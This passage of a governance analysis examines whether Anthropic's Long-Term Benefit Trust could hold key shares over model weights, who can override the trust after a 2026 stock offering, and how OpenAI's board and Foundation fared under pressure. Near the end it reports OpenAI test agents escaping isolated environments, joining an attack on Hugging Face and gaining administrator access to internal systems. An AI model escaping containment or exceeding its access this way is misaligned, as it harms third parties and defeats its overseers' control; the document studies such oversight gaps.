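American law is stricter about a similar temptation in banking. A senior government examiner of a bank generally cannot work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. The examiner can inspect the bank's records and criticise its management, but usually cannot stop a particular transaction on the spot. A keyholder would have roughly that power over a model, which is a reason to hold keyholders to a rule at least as strict.

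If Cuéllar had personally held a key share, he would have taken it with him into the company it was meant to restrain, unless someone had cancelled it and issued a new one before he started work. The trust's membership has changed on seven dates since December 2023, four of them in 2026, so any arrangement that gives shares to individual trustees has to handle changes that frequent.

### What the trustees know about AI

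In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that it intended the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same fields it listed in 2023. The current trustees cover the last three well and add economics and physics, but AI safety expertise is less evident among them.

Technical AI safety expertise was never the trust's main strength. Three of the five founding trustees ran charities, and Matheny ran a policy research organisation. Only Christiano had made his career in the field, where he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He left in April 2024, and nobody with a similar background has joined in the 32 months since. The newer trustees' expertise in security, law, economics and science has therefore mostly replaced experience of running charities.

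This change is reasonable for a body that elects directors. The trustees' main task is to judge people, and Bernanke and Fontaine have spent decades working with the sort of people who might join a very large company's board. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's part in competition between nations. Bernanke also led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has made large decisions quickly with poor information. Well-known trustees are also harder to intimidate, because the resignation of a former Federal Reserve chair would be front-page news. Trustees have to bring that standing themselves, whereas a trust can hire a security engineer. Mowshowitz's complaint that the LTBT is not a safety body matters less while its main job is to elect directors.

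A keyholder's work is different. Imagine that Anthropic asks the trust to unlock an unreleased model on a second group of machines for 72 hours, so that engineers can train it further on computer security problems. Before agreeing, a careful keyholder would want to know:

- whether the new machines keep the same logs as the old ones
- who could copy the weights off them during those three days
- what is in the training data, and whether it could teach the model to favour particular people
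- whether the amount of computing requested fits the stated purpose.

A good security engineer would quickly ask these questions. A former central banker would more likely ask an expert, and if that expert works for Anthropic, the company is in effect checking its own request. The trustees could still judge whether the purpose sounds legitimate and whether the right executives had signed the request, but they would have trouble telling whether it described what the engineers actually planned to do.

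Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap. He has led large scientific projects, uses AI tools daily in his research and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He should be able to spot a weak technical argument, though his field is cosmology, not computer security.

On balance, the present trust could hold a key share responsibly only if it had its own technical help. A reasonable minimum would be two technically trained trustees, or one trustee supported by permanent staff who answer to the trust and can inspect Anthropic's systems directly. If the trust relied on a single seat reserved for an engineer, one vacancy could leave it without any technical judgment for a year or more. The trustees' right to request resources might cover such staff, but it is a weak basis for a permanent post because the company can refuse unreasonable expense.

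### Terms for a trustee who holds a key share

A keyholder trustee needs a longer term that nobody can cut short because of an unwelcome refusal. Five-year terms without re-election would suit a trust with five seats, because one seat would come up each year. Any fee should be fixed for the whole term and paid from money that Anthropic has already handed over. A protected term would make a poor trustee hard to remove, so the trust would need a removal procedure with narrow grounds, such as misconduct or repeated failure to respond, and a decision-maker outside the company.

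A long term protects trustees from being pushed out, but they can still choose to leave. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left within a year of their appointments, and only Shah has served for more than three. Candidates with demanding jobs may refuse a five-year commitment to answer urgent requests at night, particularly if it is unpaid. The trust might have to accept less famous people who have more time.

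A bar on later employment would address the incentive that Cuéllar's move exposed. Two years would be reasonable, and the bar should cover consulting and advisory work as well as ordinary jobs. It would have to bind both Anthropic and the trustee. It would also need careful drafting, because Anthropic is based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a job.

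The bar would make it hardest to recruit trustees with the skills the trust most lacks. A retired central banker gives up little by promising not to work for Anthropic, but a 35-year-old security researcher gives up one of the few employers that do the work she is best at, and will probably want to be paid for it. Anthropic would also lose the chance to hire people it has come to trust. A less restrictive rule, worth having with or without the bar, would require trustees to disclose their first serious conversation about a job at Anthropic and take no part in key decisions from then on.

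The trust also needs named alternates, already elected by the trustees, vetted and trained to step in at once. The four vacancies the trustees have filled since 2023 lasted more than 13 months on average, and an empty seat could leave too few people to approve an urgent request. Alternates would also cover illness, travel and conflicts of interest. But the trust would have to pay them and keep them in practice, and each would be another target for bribery or threats. The trust can limit that danger by giving alternates no usable key share until the handover, but then someone must be able to issue one within hours, and that person would need oversight too.

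## Find out who can override or rewrite the trust

Since Anthropic's stock offering closed in November 2026, the company's founders and employees have apparently been able to overrule the LTBT if they act together. Outside investors probably can't do so alone while the founders keep their special share. The founders have good reason to protect the mission from investors, so this arrangement is fairly safe for a trust that elects directors. It is much less safe for a trust that holds a key share, because the share would exist partly to restrain the same founders and employees who could overrule the trust.

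Anthropic has changed the rules more than once since 2023, and much of the published commentary describes versions that no longer apply.

### The 2023 failsafe

In a 2023 passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, Anthropic wrote that stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" of them agreed. It called this a failsafe and said the required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained power, but it gave no percentages.

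Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This was possible only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the directors.
- A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, whatever the trustees think.

The same amendment rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company, so someone who wanted to weaken the trust would not have found one of these documents easier to amend than the others.

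The lawyers' main argument for the failsafe was that the design was untested. Without a failsafe, a drafting mistake could become permanent. The trustees also choose their own successors, so if a faction took over the trust or the trustees stopped doing the job, nobody above them could fix it. The lawyers added that stockholders needed some protection against the trustees. They justified the rising thresholds by saying that experience would accumulate and that the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful.

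The argument is reasonable, but the final decision rests with the stockholders, whose pressure the trust was meant to offset. Whether that matters depends on how many of them have to agree, which outsiders could not find out in 2023.

### The thresholds in the 2024 charter

The percentages became public in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and quoted the relevant clauses in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Amending the charter to change the trust's rights required approval from 75% of the board and enough of the stockholders.

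There were two ways to get enough stockholder support. One was to win a separate vote in each of three groups: the founders, the investors in the company's first large funding round (Series A), and the holders of other voting preferred stock. The other was to win a larger proportion of all the votes together, excluding the trust's own. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which typically has priority over common stock in a sale or liquidation.

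| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes, all three needed** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or one combined vote** | | |
| All general votes, excluding the trust's | At least 75% | At least 85% |
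| **And in either case** | | |
| Board of directors | At least 75% | At least 75% |

Stein-Perlman considered the bar that applied until November 2025 "pretty low". He also thought Anthropic's description of the failsafe would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to these thresholds. The thresholds rose only once, a year after the trust had gained its full power, rather than in steps as its power grew. Until then, the separate votes needed only simple majorities.

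The separate votes gave a lot of influence to a few early investors. According to a comment under the same post, the Series A round raised $124 million, and its investors included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk. That is less than a thousandth of the $141 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Yet the Series A investors could block a change that the founders and all the later investors wanted, unless its supporters reached 85% of the combined vote.

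The board vote protected the trust well once the trust's directors were in place. On a five-member board, a 75% vote requires four directors. If the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken the trust. With only one trust director on a full board, the other four could reach 75% on their own, so the trustees' slowness in filling seats also weakened this protection.

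But the board vote applied only to the charter. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, it did not necessarily prevent changes to the trust agreement, which outsiders still couldn't read.

### The September 2026 charter

In October 2026, loops read the charter Anthropic had adopted the month before and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. So loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

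This may not have been a change. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had already noticed two clauses that seemed to conflict. One set the thresholds for changing the trust's rights. The other seemed to stop Anthropic from removing the trust's powers while its Class T stock existed, and the stock would exist until the trust agreed to convert it. He called his reading "crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood.

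Delaware law gives that reading some support. If a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, the holders of that class generally get a separate vote on it, even if they have no vote on other matters. The trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it could block such an amendment. The 85% vote would then be required in addition to the trust's consent.

But Anthropic and its lawyers had both written that stockholders could act without the trustees. All of these statements could be true if the failsafe worked through the trust agreement. The agreement might, for example, let a large enough majority of stockholders replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. The trust would then formally consent, and the charter's consent requirement would give no protection.

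It therefore matters which document contains the override. Any charter amendment becomes public when Anthropic files it with Delaware, but the company had no duty to file the trust agreement there. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic would probably have to disclose a change that mattered to investors, though perhaps only after making it.

A merger could also bypass the trust. A Delaware company can merge into a new company with a different charter, and the separate class vote doesn't automatically apply to mergers. A merger needs approval from the board and from a majority of the general vote. The founders now have that majority. Four Class T directors could block board approval, but while one of their seats is vacant, the chief executive's tie-break could get a merger through. The Class T directors might still prevent a vote by staying away from the meeting.

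The drafters have probably dealt with this, since Stein-Perlman thought the 2024 charter's protections for the Class T stock seemed good. It is easy to check by seeing whether the clause protecting the stock covers changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", or uses similar words.

### The founders' special share

Until 2026 the founders had no extra votes. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give them some, to help protect them from outside shareholders. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its stockholders to approve the plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that the seven founders own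 roughly equal and fairly modest stakes, so without extra votes they would have limited voting power once the public could buy shares.

The plan is now in force. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the new charter includes the Class F share, citing the final prospectus, which replaced the S-1 draft when the company sold its shares. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the share's 50.1% of the general vote. According to Popular AI, the Founder LLC, which holds the share, began with Dario and Daniela Amodei and their five co-founders: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark.

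Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. The other 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offering price.

The Class F share does not vote on Class T directors, so the founders can't use it to take the trust's board seats. But they may have some influence over one of them. Zinner's chart of the new structure includes "an additional approval requirement for one seat" of the trust's four, without naming who gives the approval. If the founders give it, the trust can elect only three of the seven directors by itself, and its majority depends on the people it is supposed to oversee. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, so this detail needs checking against the prospectus. That check should come early because the requirement determines whether the trustees can fill their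 vacant seat alone.

Zinner also reports that the trustees elect new trustees by majority vote and must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so a founder learns of each candidate in advance.

### When the founders disagree or leave

If a majority of the founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, all of its votes go one way. Otherwise, its votes generally split in the same proportion as those of the Class A stockholders. If Class A splits 60–40 on a proposal, for example, the Class F votes and the overall result also split 60–40. The Class A stockholders, who include the founders, therefore decide the outcome when the founders can't agree.

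The majority is counted among the founders who remain in the Founder LLC. If all seven remain, four have to agree. If only three remain, two are enough, and those two could be the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Someone judging a key arrangement meant to last for decades should plan for the possibility that two people will control 50.1% of the vote.

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. One or two founders could presumably still vote it during that time. It matters whether a founder who quits Anthropic can stay in the LLC, and the founders' agreement should settle that.

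Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A stockholders hold all the general votes and elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But the founders' protection against investors ends at the same time, so an assessor needs to know who can override the trust both before and after. A rule that requires the Class F holder's consent might lapse with the share, or might pass that power to someone else.

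The S-1 also includes a provision for the trust losing its Class T stock. According to KSL, the filing describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This is a weak safeguard because the new holder would choose most of the directors. The provision suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought the trust could lose its stock, which is hard to reconcile with a charter under which nothing can happen to the stock without the trust's consent.

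### What the employees add

The powers of the employees' Class E stock are less clear. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After the S-1 came out, Popular AI described it as voting on "specified protections". Mowshowitz went further and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

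These accounts are consistent if the tie is between the founders and the trust. The founders would propose a change, the trustees would refuse, and the employees would decide. This is an inference from three short descriptions, and the actual mechanism may be more complicated.

Mowshowitz's list of takeaways doesn't include the size of the employee vote needed to overrule the trust, which matters more than any other number in this section. If a company has 6,000 eligible employees and half of them vote, a simple majority of votes cast would let the founders overrule the trust with the support of about 1,500 employees. A threshold of 75% of all eligible employees would require 4,500, so the founders would lose even if everyone who voted agreed with them. The charter or the trust agreement should contain the actual figure.

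The founders also manage the employees whose votes they would need. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. An assessor should check whether they also lose it when Anthropic dismisses them, how soon new staff receive it, and whether the ballot is secret. If executives can add and remove voters quickly, the employee vote is a weaker check than it looks.

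There is a good case for involving employees. They know more than any outsider about how the company behaves, and many joined because of its mission. But many also own stock, which could lose value if the trust slowed the company down. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Anthropic's staff might well side with their founders too, particularly if a trustee's refusal to release a key share had stopped their work.

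The 2026 changes are a useful test of the trust. If the founders and employees gained a new power to overrule it, under the 2023 rules either the trustees agreed or a supermajority of stockholders imposed the change. In September the trust had only three members (Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke), so if the change needed their consent and a majority was enough, two people could have given it. Before offering the trust a key share, an assessor should ask how the trustees voted, whether they had their own lawyers, and what they asked for in return.

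### A hypothetical vote to remove the trust

If, for example, the old 85% threshold still applied and the founders' 50.1% counted towards it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points to remove the trust. Class A stockholders have 49.9 points between them, so the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

The founders already have some of those votes, because they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Around a third of these are non-voting shares that belong to Amazon, Google and the fund, leaving at most about 11 billion Class A shares. On these rough figures, the founders' Class A shares add about 7 points to their 50.1%, and the founders would still need about 65% of everyone else's votes.

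| Hypothetical situation | Class A votes needed to reach 85% |
|---|---|
| Founders vote to remove the trust | About 70% |
| Same, counting the founders' own Class A shares | About 65% of the rest |
| Founders can't agree, so Class F copies Class A | 85% |
| Class F no longer exists | 85% |
| Founders vote to keep the trust | Impossible, since Class A has only 49.9% of the total |

The old threshold counted all outstanding votes, so not voting would have had the same effect as voting to keep the trust. Many small investors never vote, so the founders would need the support of nearly all the large investment funds. The funds might agree if they thought the trust was costing them money.

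Two of the contracts Anthropic published with its S-1 could bring the founders closer to being able to override or rewrite the trust. Rijo reports that the contracts permanently give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock. The founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and arrangements like these would let one founder vote shares that he or the others had given away. The number of votes these contracts cover is worth finding out.

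The example only gives a sense of scale, because Anthropic has almost certainly replaced the old thresholds. Several of them relied on preferred stock, which normally converts into common stock when a company goes public, and the S-1 describes only classes of common stock. If the founders now need only the employees' support to override the trust, as Mowshowitz's summary suggests, public stockholders have lost a veto. Under the old 85% rule, holders of about 30% of the Class A votes could have blocked an override.

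### What investors can do

In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could use against the trust, reporting on a paper that still ranked Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. The new share structure probably prevents investors from using it alone, at least for now. While the Class F share exists, Class A can't have more than 49.9% of the general vote, so outside stockholders can't win such a vote without the founders.

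Amazon and Google, the two investors that worried people most, hold Class N stock and have no general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, before counting the last of the shares sold to the public. (Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which doesn't match the 14.6%, but the cap may leave out some of its shares.) Amazon was already under this restriction earlier in the year, when Fortune (2026) reported that its holding, then worth about $74 billion on paper, consisted of non-voting preferred stock and notes that could convert into shares. Anthropic announced on November 20 that another $26 billion of Class N stock went to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

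Class N stock generally becomes voting Class A stock when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares this way, stock representing about 28% of the company would gain votes. For now, those votes would only dilute other Class A stockholders, because the founders' 50.1% of the vote is fixed. After the Class F share ended, they would count in full.

An activist fund could then try to buy enough shares to remove the trust, replace the management with people who cared more about profit, and sell once the price had risen. This would be very expensive, since the Amazon and Google stakes alone were worth roughly $400 billion at the offering price. A more realistic danger is that large investors who already own shares agree that the trust has become a nuisance.

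Investors can also apply pressure without voting. Several supply Anthropic's chips or computing capacity, and their contracts determine when the company can draw on promised funding and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. These rights are still a reason to treat an investor's lack of votes as only partial protection.

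### The right to enforce the trust

Someone who enforces the trust asks a court to make the trustees follow its existing rules, while an override changes those rules or removes the people who apply them.

Anthropic and its larger long-term stockholders have the right to enforce the trust. Stein-Perlman at first suspected that this right was an easy way to subvert it. He later wrote, in a comment under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had told him the right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this, but it makes sense, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else needs that right.

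However, the trust's purpose is broad enough to cause arguments. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. Another commenter under Stein-Perlman's post wondered whether this obliges them to ensure that Anthropic makes a profit. If it does, an investor could sue over a decision that cost billions for what looked like a small gain in safety. A court would probably give the trustees wide discretion, but even a weak lawsuit takes time and money, so they should know in advance who would pay for their defence.

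The lawyers describe the qualifying stake as a percentage of the company's equity and do not mention votes. If the trust agreement uses the same wording, Amazon and Google may be able to sue the trustees even though they can't vote. Few others could, because 1% of Anthropic is worth about $14 billion at the offering price.

Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company itself sues the trustees. If every Class T seat were filled, the Class T directors could refuse to bring a case against the trustees who elected them, but they might not be able to if a seat were vacant. Any such case would almost certainly be brought in Delaware. The trust has an additional administrative trustee there, a trust institution with narrow powers, to make sure that Delaware's law and courts apply.

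These rights would matter more if the trust held a key share. If its agreement listed the grounds for refusing to use the share, anyone with the right to enforce the agreement could ask a judge whether a refusal was valid. That would be a useful check on careless trustees, but it would also give the company another way to pressure careful ones.

### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman suggested in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Stockholders could overrule it at some undisclosed threshold, and a few large investors might own enough shares to reach it. Even if they never used this power, the trustees might avoid doing anything investors disliked because they knew they could be overruled. He also took the secrecy as a bad sign, because a company with a strong trust would have had good reason to publish the details.

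After he got the charter, he wrote that all his concerns still stood in some form, but that he was mildly reassured to find nothing terrible. He later tried to work out who owned which shares and tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable", though he admitted that public information was not good enough for a proper calculation. By then he was more worried that the trust had not replaced the two trustees who had left.

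His original worry about investors now looks much weaker, since the largest investors have no general vote and the rest can't outvote the founders. The secrecy has also mostly ended. The idea that an unused override can influence trustees is still good, but it now applies to an override by the founders and employees. A trustee who is thinking of opposing Dario Amodei has to consider whether he could persuade three other founders and enough of the staff to overrule her.

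Many people would see founder control as an advantage. In its S-1, as quoted by KSL, Anthropic called the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company because of concerns about AI safety and have pledged to give away most of their shares. An investor who wanted to remove the trust to increase profits would have to persuade them first. On this view, the founders and the trust protect each other, because the trust appoints most of the board and the founders defend the trust against investors.

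That works as long as the danger comes from outside and the founders' judgment stays sound while they run one of the most valuable companies in the world, against competitors who may be less careful. The founders could sincerely come to believe that the mission required using a model in a way the trustees thought reckless. Their commitment to the mission would then make them more willing to overrule the trust.

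The trust can change the board's membership without asking investors, and the founders would need allies to stop it, so "powerless" is too strong. But there is no known case of the trustees using their powers against the founders' wishes. Until there is one, or until the documents show that an override is very hard, it is safer to assume that the trust can resist investors much better than it can resist the founders.

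### The documents to read

On October 22, 2026, more than three years after Anthropic introduced the trust, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz still described it as opaque. Stein-Perlman had asked the company to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it confidentially. Earlier in October, loops repeated the request. The trust agreement came out with the S-1 four days after the article.

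Rijo's list of the exhibits shows where to look:

| Document | Exhibit | What to find |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and bylaws | 3.1 to 3.5 | The votes needed to change or remove the Class T stock, what Class E votes on, whether the protections cover mergers, and who must approve the trust's fourth director |
| Trust agreement | 99.1 | Who can amend or dissolve the trust or replace its trustees, at what threshold, and who can enforce it |
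| Founders' agreement | 99.2 | How the founders decide their vote, and when a founder counts as having left |
| Stockholders' agreement | Among 10.1 to 10.14 | Whether it limits how the trust votes its stock |
| Two charity proxies | Among 10.1 to 10.14 | How many votes they give the chief executive |

The Voting Agreement that worried loops may no longer apply, because such agreements usually end when a company goes public. The stockholders' agreement could contain similar terms, so it is worth checking for them.

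Anthropic's filings include both the charter it used as a private company and newer documents, and the company amended its S-1 before the registration took effect on November 18. The assessor should therefore start from the final prospectus and check that each document is the version in force after the offering closed. The assessor should also ask for any side letter or other unpublished contract that the trust agreement refers to, because a single sentence in it could change who controls the trust.

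## Compare how other mission-controlled companies have behaved under pressure

Other mission bodies have been most reliably effective on narrow questions where the company had agreed in advance to comply. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has formally requested two model delays without meeting resistance, and Meta takes down posts when its Oversight Board rules against them. Mission bodies have had much less success replacing a popular leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days, although nobody had the legal power to overrule it. Refusing to use a key share is a narrow decision, which is encouraging for key custody, but a refusal that mattered enough could become a fight over who runs the company.

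### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most paid work better than people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for larger models. The nonprofit's board kept control, but investors still gained influence. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, some of Dario Amodei's team thought the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Sam Altman had told them. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic.

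OpenAI's board was very strong on paper, and no investor had a seat on it. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis, a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board alone would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so the board could in principle cut off OpenAI's largest investor from later models.

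Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article on the affair, list the six directors: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman chaired the board but didn't know about the meeting. The other directors removed him from the board the same day, and he resigned from the company. At a 2026 trial, Sutskever said he had already been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

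The board's legal power gave it no hold on the people and companies that kept OpenAI running:

- **Staff.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.
- **Investors.** Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Other investors pressed for Altman's return.
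- **Computing.** Microsoft also supplied most of OpenAI's computing, so staff who moved there could have carried on with similar machines.

Altman's critics inside the company changed sides. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the board about problems with his management, and the directors made her interim chief executive. She pushed to rehire him, and they replaced her. According to 中国企业家杂志, she was then the first to sign the staff letter, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed it too. Murati still testified in the 2026 trial that Altman had undermined her and didn't always tell the truth. An assessor therefore can't infer much from her signature about whether she thought the board's complaints were wrong. She may have signed because she thought the company would collapse without him.

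Altman returned four days after his dismissal. As Stokel-Walker notes, D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to remove him and stayed on the board. The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no employees, even though nobody had outvoted them or beaten them in court.

The directors also weakened their own position by not explaining themselves to the staff and by having no successor ready who would support the decision. A better-prepared board might have lasted longer. The episode doesn't clearly show what happens when a board refuses something on safety grounds, because an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust. OpenAI's summary of the review added that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety.

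A keyholder would have an advantage over OpenAI's 2023 board because it can refuse a request and then do nothing, while directors who dismiss a chief executive have to find a replacement and keep the company working. But the threat of mass resignation would still work on trustees who cared about the company, and a key protects only copies of the weights that can't be used without it. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own cloud under licence, so even if the board had been able to lock the weights on OpenAI's machines, staff could still have gone to work for a company that had them.

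### What the OpenAI Foundation gained in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and make the nonprofit a minority stockholder with a charitable budget. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had to decide whether to object. OpenAI changed its plan and completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general had won. The coalition considered the result much better than the original proposal but still a loss for the public.

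The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. It controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, through special stock called Class N, which has nothing to do with Anthropic's non-voting stock of the same name. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). While the Foundation holds this stock:

- It alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.
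- The company needs its written approval to change the stated mission, sell itself or create new stock that votes on directors.
- The company also needs its approval for any change that would particularly harm the Class N stock's rights, "including by way of merger or otherwise".
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

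The wording about mergers closes the gap an assessor should look for in Anthropic's charter. The Foundation also has a better claim to resources than the LTBT, whose requests Anthropic can sometimes refuse. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

Anthropic's directors must balance the company's mission against stockholders' financial interests, but OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Delaware News (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, secured similar commitments on control and on the mission.

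The biggest difference from the LTBT is that a public official can enforce some of this. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan, at the Foundation's expense, and take a dispute to court in San Francisco. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but directors who planned to surrender their powers would have to tell someone with no stake in the company.

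The Foundation's control still has limits. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that stockholders can also remove OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. If each share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about 90% of the other owners' votes. That would be hard to get, but the required percentage falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks. The stockholders also can't choose the replacement. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation would keep its control of the board even if it sold its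 whole stake.

That stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation can easily afford its own engineers and lawyers, but it also loses heavily on paper whenever OpenAI's value falls, and it stands to receive more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The money goes to charity, not to the directors, but people who run a charity usually want it to have more. The LTBT's Class T stock doesn't create this incentive because it has no economic rights.

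### How the Foundation has used its powers

The safety committee has become more independent. When the board created it in May 2024, its members included Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported this testimony in a September review of how well OpenAI was keeping its promises. The testimony is the best evidence so far that a mission body inside an AI company can say no on safety grounds and be obeyed. It would be stronger if OpenAI published which models the committee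 delayed, for how long and why, because a two-week delay that executives half wanted is a much easier test than refusing a launch they had promised to investors.

The committee's role in a more serious episode is unknown. In spring 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing found ways out of their isolated environments. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". In July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and copied some of its private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

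Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. The models were still in testing, so the committee's power to halt a release did nothing to contain them. A keyholder would be no more able to contain a model in testing if the company needed the keyholder's share only for a release. To cover testing, the arrangement would have to require the share before engineers load an unreleased model onto machines that could reach the internet. Even that would fail if, as here, the company wrongly believed the machines were isolated.

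Staffing is another weakness. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working full-time on oversight of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. His description is odd, because the Foundation's committee can stop the company's releases, and it suggests that the Foundation's leaders see oversight as a minor part of its work.

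The committee gained a specialist in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the LTBT's founding trustees, to the committee and to the Foundation's board. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet OpenAI's late-October deadline for having a second Foundation-only director. On a strict reading he might not qualify, because the memorandum refers to a "current" director and he was new.

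Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over three years. OpenAI's safety committee therefore includes someone who openly considers the company's safety work inadequate and who has the technical background the LTBT has lacked since he left it. His presence is a better sign of independence than any clause in the memorandum, but he has one vote, and outsiders don't yet know how he has used it.

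### Could the Foundation dismiss Altman today?

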